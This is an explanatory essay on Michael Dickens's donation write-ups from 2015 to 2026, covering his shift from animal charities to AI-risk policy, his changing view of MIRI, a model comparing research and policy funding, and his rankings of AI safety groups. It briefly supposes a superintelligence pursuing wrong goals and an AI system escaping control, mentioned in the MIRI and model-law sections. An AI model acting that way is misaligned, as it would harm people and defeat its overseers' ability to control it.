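# Michael Dickens's donation write-ups: how he has judged MIRI, AI safety charities and grantmakers since 2015

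## What are Michael Dickens's donation write-ups, and where has his money gone?

Michael Dickens is a private donor and essayist who publishes long accounts of where he gives his money and why. He writes for readers in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. He posts on the movement's main discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum, and on his own blog, Philosophical Multicore (2026), which covers moral philosophy and AI. On the blog in September 2026, he reported the results of a quiz on population ethics (the question of how to value people who may or may not come to exist), and two weeks later he wrote about what could go wrong after a pause in AI development. Dickens is not an AI researcher. He wrote in 2024 that he had no expertise in AI, and a year later that he was not qualified to evaluate AI policy organisations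 but did not trust anyone else enough to do it for him.

Dickens's moral views explain much of his giving. In 2015 he described himself as a hedonistic utilitarian, someone who thinks pleasant and unpleasant experiences are what matters, whoever has them. So he cares about animals and about beings who will live in the distant future. His concern for future beings leads him to support work on existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. He also wants to help animals, and has often suspected that people who worry about extinction forget them. His donations have moved between these two causes for a decade.

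Dickens published full write-ups in 2015 (*My Cause Selection*), in 2016, and every November from 2024 to 2026. *Where Some People Donated in 2017* (Dickens, 2018) collected other donors' explanations of their gifts and included a short entry of his own. He began the 2024 post by admitting that he had not thought seriously about where to donate for some time.

In his posts, Dickens chooses a cause and then compares organisations within it. He came to this order by trial. In 2015 he looked into charities across many causes, partly to put off choosing between the causes, and a year later he judged that this had been a poor use of time. In later posts he also gives credences, or degrees of belief stated as percentages, for many of his claims. In 2024, for example, he was 90% confident that climate change is not a serious existential threat and 95% confident that engineered pandemics are considerably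 less likely than AI to cause extinction. Most of these percentages are judgements rather than calculations, but they show how firmly he holds each claim.

Dickens estimated that the work took about 100 hours in 2015 and 40 in 2016. In the opening line of *Where I Am Donating in 2026*, which Philosophical Multicore sent to subscribers on 17 November, he says he did not want to spend 200 hours on the decision as he had the year before. Two hundred hours for a planned gift of $40,000 is an hour for every $200, which is hard to justify unless the research also influences other people's donations. By his count, the 2015 essay did persuade readers to give about $40,000 to his favourite charities. In a comment on *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025), one reader wrote that the posts had inspired a large part of almost $30,000 in gifts over the previous year, though the reader could not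 say where the money would have gone otherwise.

### Plans and payments

Dickens usually announces a choice before he pays, so that commenters have a chance to change his mind. An announced sum is therefore a plan until something else confirms it. Several recipients need a word of introduction:

- Raising for Effective Giving (REG) raised money for other charities, at first among poker players.
- The Good Food Institute promotes alternatives to animal products.
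- The Sentience Institute studies how people come to extend moral concern to more kinds of being.
- The Global Priorities Institute did academic research on which problems deserve attention first.
- PauseAI US organises protests and lobbying for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and PauseAI Global supports volunteers who do similar work.
- The AI Safety and Governance Fund tests which messages about AI risk persuade people.
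- Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place.

| Round | Choice or plan | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | REG | Dickens referred in 2016 to having made the donation |
| 2016 | $20,000 to the Good Food Institute | Dickens gave the date as early 2017 |
| Between the 2016 and 2024 posts | Sentience Institute, later the Global Priorities Institute | Dickens mentioned both in 2024, without sums or dates |
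| 2024 | $30,000 to PauseAI US | Dickens called it his main recipient a year later, without repeating the sum |
| 2024 | $5,000 to PauseAI Global | Paid before the post appeared |
| 2024 | $5,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund | Paid, but the records disagree on the amount |
| 2024 | $200 to Lightcone Infrastructure | Paid in two gifts of $100 |
| 2025 | $40,000 to PauseAI US | A plan as of November 2025 |

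Sources differ by about $5,000 on how much Dickens gave the AI Safety and Governance Fund. He planned to give it $5,000 in November 2024, and in his 2025 post he wrote that he had given $10,000. The fund raised money on Manifund, a website where projects post funding requests and donors pay them directly. *Testing and spreading messages to reduce AI x-risk*, the fund's page on the site, lists his contribution as $5,050. His account shows that he gave $50 early on and $5,000 some months later, at about the time he deposited $10,000 with the site. He may have remembered the deposit as the gift. He may equally have sent the fund a second $5,000 by some other route, which Manifund's ledger would not record. It is safe to say that he gave at least $5,050.

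The same account records a few smaller gifts, including $451 for stipends to PauseAI volunteers on top of the $5,000. Dickens explained in a comment that paying through Manifund was "kind of a pain", but that he used it because its funding requests prompted organisations to share useful information that they left off their own websites. He gave the $200 to Lightcone as a reward for a fundraising page that had changed his mind about the organisation.

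Dickens split his 2024 donations with some reluctance, because he accepts the standard argument that a small donor should give everything to one charity. The argument depends on the effect of the next dollar given, which can differ greatly from that of the average dollar. A charity's best uses of money get funded first, so each further dollar tends to do a little less, but a gift of a few thousand dollars seldom reduces that effect enough to make the donor's second choice better. Dickens made an exception because the AI Safety and Governance Fund was so small that he did not want to supply too much of its budget, and because he had donated to PauseAI Global before his research led him to rank PauseAI US above it.

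Tax law also limits where Dickens can give. Most of his charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, an account whose owner takes a tax deduction when paying in and recommends grants to charities later. This money cannot go to political groups, so in 2025 he kept a separate list of organisations and congressional candidates he could support only from other money. He thought there was a good chance he would give to one of them before the end of the year.

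### Why animals won in 2016

Before 2015 Dickens supported charities with strong direct evidence, first those recommended by GiveWell, which concentrates on global poverty, and then those recommended by Animal Charity Evaluators, which covers animal advocacy. Conversations with other effective altruists turned him toward the far future, on the grounds that almost everyone who will ever live, and so almost all possible wellbeing, will be there. He took seriously the objection that such work lacks feedback, since donors can't find out whether a theorem made a future AI safer as easily as they can find out whether bed nets arrived.

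Dickens's finalists in 2015 were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI alignment research group, Animal Charity Evaluators, and REG. He leaned toward AI safety as a cause, but he worried that an AI built to serve humans might be bad for animals. With REG, he didn't have to choose between the two causes, because it sent money to both of the other finalists and, by his estimate, raised more for them than it cost to run.

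A year later he tentatively chose animal advocacy. He wrote that he could think of plenty of good reasons to prefer x-risk, and that further study of charities in many fields was unlikely to settle the matter. He then compared REG and Animal Charity Evaluators with two new finalists, the campaigning group Mercy for Animals and the Good Food Institute. He liked the institute because it might affect the food supply. It encouraged research on cell-cultured meat, helped founders start companies, and pressed restaurants and grocers to sell more plant-based products. When he spoke to its staff that September, it had raised about $1.5 million of its $2.6 million goal. He expected to learn something from its results because no other animal charity worked the same way.

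Dickens meant to rely heavily on a quantitative model. It started from a prior, an assumption about how effective charities tend to be, and adjusted each raw estimate toward it, moving less certain estimates further. The institute's raw estimate was higher than the one for campaigns that persuade people to eat less meat, but also less certain. After the adjustment, the institute came out ahead on near-term suffering and behind on the far future. Dickens thought this made no sense, because he expected the two effects to rise and fall together. He trusted the near-term figures more, so he based his decision on them. That was defensible, but he believed nearly all the value lay in the far future, so by setting aside the far-future result he relied on the model less than he had intended.

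He also had to explain away a sceptical report from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, which had concluded that cultured meat would stay too expensive for a long time. Dickens found real gaps in the report, since two of its three cost calculations were old and the funder agreed that the third was inaccurate. He thought the strongest reply was that trained cell biologists would not spend their careers on the problem if it were hopeless. This is weak evidence, because the biologists who join a speculative field are the ones who already believe in it.

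### The turn to existential risk

By 2024, Dickens had leaned for more than ten years toward longtermism, the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to effects on the distant future. Yet he had never given directly to an organisation working on existential risk (x-risk). He attributed this to his emotions. The scale of animal suffering today made other causes seem irresponsible to him, people in the x-risk field often ignored animals, and talk of "human extinction" seemed to him to leave out every other sentient creature. He had supported the Global Priorities Institute as a way to pay someone else to think about the problem. He concluded that he had been "stupidly letting my emotional distaste toward x-risk sway my decision-making". The danger from AI had also become more vivid to him, although his estimate of its probability had not really risen.

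His case for switching to x-risk work was closer than that confession suggests. He was 99% confident that work on the far future of animals was far more neglected, meaning that it received far less money or labour relative to its importance. But he was 75% confident that x-risk work would do more good per extra dollar if the two had equal funding, because animals would probably fare well under a friendly AI. He was 65% confident that x-risk work was still the better use of money at actual funding levels.

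Dickens also ranked x-risk above global priorities research by a similar margin, with a credence of 70%. He thought that nobody could fully align an AI (make it pursue the goals its makers intend) without solving some deep problems in ethics, but that without alignment humanity would die out before solving them. He favored x-risk because a mostly friendly AI might leave time to solve the remaining problems, whereas he saw essentially no chance of solving the ethical problems before advanced AI arrived, however much money the research received.

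### Animals again, in 2025

Within a year, Dickens returned to one of his earlier worries. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation for which he was writing a report on AI safety, asked him to consider work on making advanced AI good for animals. He declined at first, for the reason he had given in 2024, but a short argument changed his mind. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI aligned to humans will also be good for animals, and so a 20% chance that it will not. Work on making AI good for animals receives far less than 20% of the funding that AI safety receives. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent, the next dollar does more good on the animal problem.

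The argument depends on the chance that AI turns out misaligned, which Dickens did not include. If that chance is *m*, the chance of an AI that is aligned to humans but bad for animals is (1 − *m*) × 0.2. With equal stakes and equal difficulty, the next dollar should go to the animal problem as long as its funding is below (1 − *m*) × 0.2 / *m* of the funding for AI safety. Dickens puts the chance of extinction at around 50%, and if *m* is also 50%, the threshold is exactly his 20%. It falls to 5% if *m* is 80% and to about 1% if *m* is 95%, so the argument is weaker for donors who think misalignment is more likely. The stakes may also be unequal, in either direction. Humans might flourish in a future that is bad for animals, but if animals vastly outnumber humans there, that future could be worse than an empty one.

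Dickens accepted the argument and still planned to send all $40,000 to PauseAI US. The argument compared two whole fields, but he was funding only one part of one field, public and political advocacy on AI risk, which he thought might be even more neglected than the work on animals. A pause would also give people more time to work on the animal problem. Early in November 2026, two weeks before the latest donation post, he returned to the subject in the essay *An ASI that's bad for animal welfare is probably bad for humans, too* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). If that is right, an AI that serves humans well and animals badly is less likely than it seems, and the 20% in his argument should be lower.

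## How did his view of MIRI and of alignment research change?

Dickens has thought well of MIRI since 2015, but his reasons have changed. At first he saw it as a research group that might solve the alignment problem. By 2024 he no longer expected anyone to solve that problem in time, and he liked MIRI because it had begun to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

### The case for MIRI in 2015

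In *My Cause Selection* (2015), Dickens argued that MIRI made the strongest case of any charity for an extraordinarily high impact. He believed that the far future mattered most, that an unfriendly AI could destroy it, and that a friendly AI could bring about good outcomes people could not reach on their own. Because the stakes were so high, he was willing to accept weaker evidence than he would have asked of a poverty charity.

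Since research of this kind gives donors little feedback, he looked for indirect signs that MIRI was doing it well. He had read its leaders' work and attended a workshop on one of its papers, about how computer agents could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He came away thinking MIRI was better than anyone else at identifying the important problems. But MIRI had published little before 2014, it had put out most of its papers itself, and few outsiders cited them. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, advised MIRI, but few others of his standing had endorsed its work. Nate Soares, then its director, reported that researchers in industry often told him his research questions were important. Dickens gave this little weight, because Soares had a motive to hear praise and named nobody. He also worried that the Future of Life Institute, which had just received $10 million from Elon Musk for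 AI safety, had not given MIRI larger grants.

The case for MIRI depended heavily on Dickens's impression of a few people. One commenter objected that managing a charity well is very different from doing groundbreaking mathematics, and that MIRI had been easier to support when it did more advocacy, where it had a track record. Another replied that people were coming to see public advocacy on AI risk as counterproductive, and that doing relevant research was a better way to win over researchers. Carl Shulman, one of the people who had turned Dickens toward the far future, also commented, listing MIRI's achievements. He said it had brought the issue to Russell's attention, played a key part in creating the Future of Life Institute, and helped substantially with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew in Musk. Most of these achievements came from persuading people, which supports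 the first commenter's point.

Dickens also asked what MIRI's staff thought about animals. He feared that researchers might teach an AI to copy current human values, and that the AI might then fill the universe with suffering wild animals. He thought this less likely than not, but the risk put him off some of the Future of Life Institute's grants, which paid for research on inferring human values. Soares reassured him by agreeing that encoding current human values in an AI would be a bad idea, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, did not think animals mattered morally at all.

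Even so, Dickens ranked the fundraising charity REG first. To compare it with MIRI, he weighted each type of charity that REG had raised money for. When he treated AI safety as the best cause, he counted a dollar to MIRI as 1, a dollar to Animal Charity Evaluators as 0.5, and a dollar to a poverty charity as 0.1. REG had raised $617,000 over four quarters, and he put its costs at $100,000. With these weights, every $10 that REG spent raised gifts worth as much as about $16 given to MIRI. With weights that favoured animal charities, the gifts were worth as much as $15 given to Animal Charity Evaluators. REG therefore looked better than the best direct charity under either set of weights.

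This result was fragile. Only $53,000 of the money went to MIRI, all in a single quarter, yet it made up a third of the weighted total. Without it, $10 of spending would have produced only about $10.30 in value. The rest of the total depended on weights that Dickens had kept close together because he distrusted arguments that one charity was 1,000 times better than another. If he had cut the other charities' weights by a little more than half, a direct gift to MIRI would have come out ahead.

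MIRI fared much the same a year later. In *Where I Am Donating in 2016* (Dickens, 2016), he was "still partial toward MIRI", noted that it was far from its fundraising target, and said he would probably choose it if he funded work on catastrophic risks. But he had already chosen animal advocacy, so he did not include MIRI among the finalists he compared with his quantitative model. He had also come to think that people trying to spread better values get more useful feedback than people trying to prevent catastrophes.

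### Why he stopped expecting research to succeed

For about a decade, Dickens had weakly believed that researchers would not solve alignment before AI reached human level. He had hoped that many more people would take up the work as the danger became obvious, but by 2024 he had concluded that this was not happening. Experts disagreed about whether "prosaic" alignment, which relies on methods much like the present ones, could work, and he was 70% confident that the field needed fundamentally new ideas. He could still hope that human-level AI would be harder to build than it looked, or that alignment would be easier, but no donation could make either more likely.

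Meanwhile he had become more hopeful about policy. He had once been even more pessimistic about it than about research, but in 2024 he was 80% confident that policy was more promising. Concern about extinction had become fairly mainstream, and SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, had won wide support before the governor vetoed it. He also trusted his own judgement more. He used to defer to people with better social skills, who expected talk of extinction to put the public off, but he now thought opinion polls had shown they were wrong.

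Dickens had stronger evidence about policy than about research. He can read a poll or a bill as well as most people, but he has no expertise in alignment, and disagreement among experts is a better reason to be uncertain about alignment research than to expect it to fail. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* he wrote that he did not expect a pause in AI development to happen either, and that he supported pushing for one only because that plan was less bad than the others. He was comparing two approaches he thought unlikely to work, so the comparison depends on how unlikely each one is.

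### A model of research and policy

In 2024 Dickens built a rough model to make the comparison. In the model, researchers solve alignment once total spending reaches a certain amount. A donation to research makes a difference only when spending would otherwise have ended just below that amount. Dickens compared this to voting, where a single vote matters only if it breaks a tie.

His median guesses were that alignment would cost about $100 billion to solve and that the world would spend about $1 billion on it. A donation could still matter despite this hundredfold gap, because he was very unsure of both figures. He thought very high and very low values were much more likely than under a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the plausible ranges for cost and spending overlapped heavily. With normal distributions, the chance of the two being nearly equal would have been negligible.

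With these inputs, which he called made-up numbers, a donation to policy did about three times as much good as a donation to research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it did more than 1,000 times as much good. Research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was close to 50%.

Dickens admitted that he built the model after deciding to fund policy. If its result had contradicted his decision, he would have changed the model, unless he could find no reasonable way to make the two agree, in which case he would have changed his mind. So the threefold advantage is not independent evidence for policy. At most, it shows that his view is consistent with some plausible set of numbers, which means little if plausible numbers can produce almost any ratio.

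A worked example shows how much the numbers matter. It borrows his two medians, but the rest is an illustration and does not use his inputs. Fix total spending, *S*, at $1 billion. Let the cost follow a log-normal distribution with a median of $100 billion, which means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of that curve, measured in factors of ten. If *σ* is 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that the cost lies between $10 billion and $1 trillion. If *σ* is 0.5, the same two-thirds range runs from about $32 billion to $316 billion. The chance that one extra dollar makes the difference is then

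φ(2/*σ*) / (*σ* × *S* × ln 10)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and the 2 is there because the median cost is two factors of ten above spending.

| Standard deviation (*σ*) | Chance that $1 billion is enough | Chance that an extra $1 million makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 1 in 8.6 million |
| 1 | 2.3% | 1 in 43,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 1 in 19,000 |

When the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the value of a marginal dollar falls about 200-fold, even though both medians stay the same. For a gift of $40,000, the chance of making the difference drops from about one in a million to one in 215 million. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 makes the dollar only 2.2 times as valuable.

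If policy has a threefold advantage when *σ* is 1, and the value of a donation to policy stays fixed, the advantage is about 600-fold when *σ* is 0.5 and 1.3-fold when *σ* is 2. Policy stays ahead in all three cases, which is some support for Dickens. But the size of its lead depends mainly on how unsure the donor is about the cost of alignment, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

The example also shows why research beats policy when success without government action is about as likely as failure. If the median cost equals total spending and *σ* is 1, an extra dollar for research is worth 7.4 times as much as it was with the hundredfold gap, which more than offsets a threefold advantage for policy.

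In 2025 Dickens put the chance of extinction at around 50% and wrote that if humanity survived, it would be through luck. Some of the lucky outcomes he listed would amount to solving alignment without government action. Prosaic methods might be good enough, for example, or AI might improve slowly enough for researchers to correct their mistakes. In other cases superintelligence might take decades longer to build, or an early disaster might frighten world leaders into acting. If easy alignment accounts for most of the 50% chance of survival, Dickens has a reason to fund research after all, even under his own model. His preference for policy is easier to defend if most of that chance comes from delay or a political response.

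Research would still be necessary during a pause. In a September 2026 essay on Philosophical Multicore, Dickens predicted that people would probably end a pause too soon, killing everyone. If he is right, the value of a pause depends partly on what researchers achieve before it ends.

### An objection from Scott Alexander

The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* that people worried about AI had swung too far from preparing alignment research toward campaigning for a pause. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He agrees that a global pause offers the best chance of survival and thinks people were right to put more effort into it after 2023, but he wants a backup plan in case the race continues. Under this plan, the companies that take alignment seriously would build a lead over the others, then use it at the last moment to pause and do alignment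 research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence.

In Dickens's model, such systems might make alignment much cheaper to solve. If the median cost in the worked example fell tenfold, with *σ* still at 1, an extra dollar for research would be worth about 4.5 times as much, again enough to reverse a threefold advantage for policy. But a private donor might not be able to supply that dollar, because the companies would do this research themselves, with their own models and computing power. Alexander's argument is therefore a stronger reason to avoid damaging the backup plan than for Dickens to send $40,000 to a research group.

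Alexander had put a related argument to Dickens in a comment in 2024. Dickens replied that it relied on several strong assumptions: that alignment is basically easy, that AI will improve gradually, and that the people who run AI companies are open to persuasion. Alexander accepted that he was assuming gradual improvement, but he thought "easy or hard" was the wrong way to frame the problem. For him, the question was whether thousands of copies of an advanced AI, doing the equivalent of a century's work, would make more progress than one brilliant human working with today's systems. Dickens evidently still had doubts two years later, when he published an essay called *How is "prosaic aligned AI" supposed to work?*

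### MIRI turns to advocacy

MIRI moved from technical research to policy advocacy in 2024, around the time Dickens changed his own mind. That November he ranked it fifth of the 28 organisations he reviewed. He credited it with being the first to recognise the alignment problem, thought its staff were competent, and trusted it not to compromise its values. Yudkowsky had also influenced many readers through his essays on rationality and a long *Harry Potter* fan fiction. Dickens thought Yudkowsky's estimate of a more than 95% chance of AI catastrophe was too high, but argued that even someone who put the chance at 40% should be doing the same things as MIRI.

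Dickens's weakest reason was that he had agreed with most of MIRI's criticisms of other people's alignment research, which he took as a sign that MIRI reasoned well. But he conceded that he did not really understand technical alignment research, so he could not easily tell whether those criticisms were sound or only persuasive.

He also had reservations about the new programme. MIRI was working on a website, a book and an online reference, and he thought none of these was an obviously good idea. He believed MIRI would address the general public, and was 60% confident that talking to policy-makers would do more good. PauseAI US also campaigned in public, but he ranked it higher because its budget was so small.

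On 20 November 2024 Dickens added a correction saying that MIRI had a technical governance team that did research to inform policy, and that it had already spoken to policy-makers in the US government. This raised his opinion of MIRI, but he left it in fifth place because such work was only part of what it did. He had spent an hour or two on each organisation, which may explain why he missed this work. The correction removed part of his main objection, though MIRI was still much better funded than PauseAI US.

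By November 2025 Dickens's view of MIRI had improved further. Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and several important people had endorsed it, including some he would not have expected. He put the launch at about the 75th percentile of what he would have predicted a year earlier, but he did not yet know whether the book would have a lasting effect.

He also preferred MIRI's policy research to any other organisation's. In his view, most policy groups look for new ideas to publish, whereas MIRI asks which policies would prevent extinction and what has to happen before governments can adopt them. Its governance team was studying how to implement a global ban on superintelligence, which was close to what Dickens wanted his donations to achieve.

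His favourite article on the danger, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), also came from MIRI. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent catastrophe. Dickens agreed with the direction of almost everything MIRI said about misaligned AI, but with less confidence, putting the danger at around 50%. He thought MIRI's policy goals made sense even for someone less certain of doom, but did not think anyone, himself included, had argued this well.

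### The "stable preference bonus"

In 2025 Dickens also gave MIRI a "stable preference bonus", because it had been his second choice in 2015 and a finalist in 2024. He took this as good evidence that he would go on liking it, and cited the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to last. Donors have some reason to care whether their preferences will last, since it is unpleasant to regret a gift a year later.

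However, MIRI changed between Dickens's two favourable reviews, from a mathematical research group in 2015 to an advocacy organisation in 2024. Both times he admired the people and how seriously they took the problem. His steady preference is evidence that he trusts them, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular project of theirs will work. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a commenter writing on MIRI's behalf acknowledged a similar problem. The commenter said that MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, so outsiders could learn little from its past except that it could succeed at something new, as it had with the book.

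MIRI's activities in 2026 bear this out. On its updates page, MIRI announced a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and a memo of Chinese statements on international AI governance. In November it launched an advertising campaign, with a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected that the video did not define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten anyone. Another user thought the campaign was fine, since plenty of people already distrusted AI companies. Dickens's ten years of favouring MIRI don't show whether the campaign is a good one, and in 2024 he himself doubted that appeals to the general public were the best approach.

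Dickens liked MIRI but did not choose it for a gift in 2015, 2016, 2024 or 2025. In 2025 he chose PauseAI US for his planned gift of $40,000, even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, was matching donations to MIRI. This is consistent with his liking for MIRI, because a donor who gives to one favourite has to pass over other good charities. But it makes the ten-year record less impressive, because he never had to ask whether a gift of his own to MIRI had been well spent, which might have tested his opinion more severely than another review.

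In a 2025 footnote, Dickens wrote that MIRI's warnings about AI appeared to have helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI. Dickens believes OpenAI greatly increased the risk of extinction, and that its founding may turn out to be the worst thing that ever happened. But he did not hold this against MIRI, because he did not think anyone could have predicted it.

Shulman's comment from September 2015 lends him some support. Although Shulman was well informed, he listed only benefits of MIRI's influence, including Musk's interest in AI safety. Three months later, Musk helped to found OpenAI. But a donor today has to consider more than whether MIRI was to blame in 2015. It is now clear that warnings about powerful AI can inspire people to build it, so the same harm would be easier to foresee. MIRI's present message probably carries less of this risk, because a demand that nobody build superintelligence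 gives readers less encouragement to try to build it safely first.

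## How does he rank AI safety organisations, and do his reasons hold up?

After Dickens decided to fund policy work, he listed every AI policy group he could find and wrote 28 reviews for *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024). He spent an hour or two on each organisation and stopped as soon as he found a reason not to give. This saves time for a donor who needs only a few good candidates. But it makes his low rankings less reliable than his high ones, because he may have stopped before he reached an organisation's best work.

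The organisations did not see his drafts. Dickens disclosed that he had friends at METR and Palisade Research. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Palisade demonstrates how AI systems can attack computers so that policy-makers take the risk seriously. He learned that he had a friend at METR only after writing its review. He thought his friendships biased him toward Palisade, and that he might have ranked it one place higher if he had not been resisting the bias.

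### The top five

Dickens looked for groups that tried to persuade policy-makers, put x-risk ahead of lesser AI problems, worked on US policy, and needed money. He ruled out most policy groups because they didn't prioritize x-risk. He ruled out ControlAI, which then worked in Britain, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which is Dutch, because they didn't work on US policy. He also ruled out the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute because they didn't need money; the Institute had an endowment of $400 million. That left PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and Palisade.

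| Place in 2024 | Organisation | Main reason for the place | Dickens's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Safety and Governance Fund | Cheap tests of messages could improve every later campaign | Optimistic, but less sure of its new projects; no further gift |
| 2 | PauseAI US | Almost nobody funds protests, and most big AI companies have their headquarters in the US | First choice |
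| 3 | Center for AI Policy | Met all four conditions, and had more political experience than Palisade and a message less likely to attract large funders | Not on his shortlists |
| 4 | Palisade Research | Met all four conditions | Still one of his favourites |
| 5 | MIRI | Strong leadership, but too broad an audience | Higher opinion than before |

The four conditions explain only the middle of this ranking. The AI Safety and Governance Fund planned to test its messages with paid advertisements and did not lobby anyone. Dickens ranked it first because its work was cheap, and he expected it to drop in the ranking quickly once it had more money.

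Dickens ranked PauseAI US above the next two groups because its approach, public advocacy, was more neglected. He would have leaned toward lobbying if the two approaches had similar funding. He estimated that almost none of the money for AI safety went to public advocacy, and that MIRI had more than 100 times as much money as PauseAI. A commenter calculated that his $30,000 would bring PauseAI US to five-sixths of its fundraising target.

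He also argued that protests suit private donors because institutions dislike funding them. That dislike could equally mean that institutions have considered protests and doubt that they work. Neglect makes a good project more attractive, but it doesn't show that the project is good, and in 2024 Dickens had little other reason to think protests were. He had long suspected that people protest mainly because it is fun, and he admitted a year later that he had backed protests on "just some vague arguments".

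Dickens's case for preferring his favourite policy groups to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, depends on how well a donor can pick. He illustrated it with invented numbers. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each producing one unit of good on average, and Lightcone makes each of them 20% better. A gift to Lightcone is then worth two units, so well-chosen policy work that produces five is a better use of the money. Under these assumptions, the policy groups are the better choice only if they are more than twice as good as average safety work. Donors who doubt that they can choose that well after an hour or two of reading have a reason to prefer Lightcone.

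ControlAI's rise shows how much one doubt could affect Dickens's rankings. In 2024 it was campaigning to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, and he thought its plan was the most concrete he had seen. But he was unsure how much credit it deserved for the policy changes it had sought, and he left it out of his top five. By the time of *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, it had won support from British politicians and expanded to the US. He tentatively made it his favourite among the political groups that his donor-advised fund could not support.

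### Judging organisations by their documents

The Center for AI Policy impressed Dickens with a model law. It would require buyers of advanced AI chips costing $30,000 to fill in a one-page registration form. The most advanced AI systems would need permits, based on the quality of their safety testing. The government would also have emergency powers to shut down a system that was escaping control. Dickens called this "a breath of fresh air", because most of the proposals he had read avoided any trade-off between safety and innovation. The centre was also well short of the $1.6 million it had budgeted for 2025.

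He took the opposite view of the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, and was 75% confident that its reports were not good. Of the two he discussed, he preferred the one that advised AI companies on managing risk. It recommended standard good practice, outside auditors without real power, and risk advisers who would challenge decisions but not make them. Dickens thought standard practice was far too weak for a technology that might kill everyone, and that the advisers should have a veto.

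The other report, on AI regulation, was a reply to a British government office. Its main proposals were to reduce inefficiency, give regulators enough expertise, find gaps in the rules, and adapt as AI advances. Dickens objected that nobody wants inefficient or ignorant regulators, so the advice gave officials nothing to act on. He called the report "mostly vacuous", though he liked one suggestion in the full text, a single regulator for all AI, which was then partly withdrawn.

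His criticism of the first report is stronger because it identifies a real disagreement about who should be able to stop a dangerous product. The second is less fair because it compares a draft law, which has to be specific, with a reply to officials, which has to address the subject they raised. Concrete proposals can also fail. Dickens did not name any legislator who had taken up the Center for AI Policy's draft, while the Center for AI Safety, which he left out of his top five, had drafted the original version of SB 1047, a bill that reached the governor's desk.

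Dickens argued more broadly that if an organisation's public reports are poor, donors have no reason to trust its private work with policy-makers. Nobody replied on behalf of the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, but one commenter thought it did most of its good in private, so its unimpressive reports might not matter. Another said that officials use guarded, coded language, so a group that is good at dealing with them will seem to outsiders to lack substance.

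Dickens replied that "trust me" is not evidence, that he opposed hiding one's beliefs, and that openness seemed to work. His example was the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. When a commenter objected that the letter was not fully open about its aims, Dickens reread it, found that it did not mention extinction, and said the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* would have been a better example. His position is sensible for a donor who can't see private work, but it only justifies withholding a gift, not concluding that the work is bad.

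### Mistakes that a draft might have caught

Several commenters thought Dickens should have let the organisations check his facts. One argued that policy groups keep some projects quiet for good reason and would correct a mistake by email but not in public. Dickens had considered contacting the organisations first but decided against it. Writing to all 28 might have delayed the post until after he had to donate, and he feared that talking to them would make him too polite. They could also reply in the comments. Another commenter defended him, arguing that small donors can only use what organisations choose to publish.

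Besides the correction about MIRI's contacts with policy-makers, the comments revealed a mistake about the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dickens had written that it did mostly alignment research. When a reader challenged this, he looked again, agreed that its publications seemed to be policy research, and could not remember why he had thought otherwise. He did not investigate further because the answer would not change his donation.

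Neither mistake changed his choice, but both were about how an organisation spends its time, which is among the easiest things to check by email. Someone who had written similar reviews said checking took only a spreadsheet, a template and a few days for replies. Dickens's worry about politeness is reasonable, but he could have sent each organisation his description of its work without his verdict.

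### The cost of fighting AI companies

Dickens was 80% confident that, at the margin, it was better to work against AI companies than with them. Most of his evidence concerned OpenAI. The company had promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research, but a year later the leaders of the alignment team complained that they had never received it. Former employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat, but after the board dismissed Sam Altman, he returned and the safety-minded members lost their seats.

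Scott Alexander objected that Dickens had counted only the failures. Lincoln could end slavery because he had won power in a government that enforced it. In Alexander's account, Jimmy Carter became governor of Georgia with racist votes and then ended segregation there. He argued that academic opinion also changes when people earn positions within a field and use them to promote a better view. He suggested that without safety-minded founders, AI might be one to five years behind, but the leading companies might have no interest in alignment.

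Alexander worried mainly about losing goodwill. He imagined Altman and other executives meeting at a critical moment to decide whether 10% or 20% of their AI systems should work on alignment. If they associated alignment with people who had spent years attacking them, they might choose the lower figure, and a few good laws might not make up for the difference. He was still open to activism, but favoured whatever achieved the most relative to the goodwill lost, and wanted to prepare for a pause campaign later, when the danger would be more obvious.

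Dickens told Alexander that he had changed his mind "toward greater uncertainty", but he still went ahead with PauseAI US as the least bad plan. In his post, he gave a partial answer to Alexander, arguing that any law strict enough to prevent extinction would cost AI companies money, so they would oppose it however politely advocates behaved. That is a good reason not to let companies write the rules, but it doesn't address the meeting Alexander described, where executives are deciding how to spend their own resources and no law is involved.

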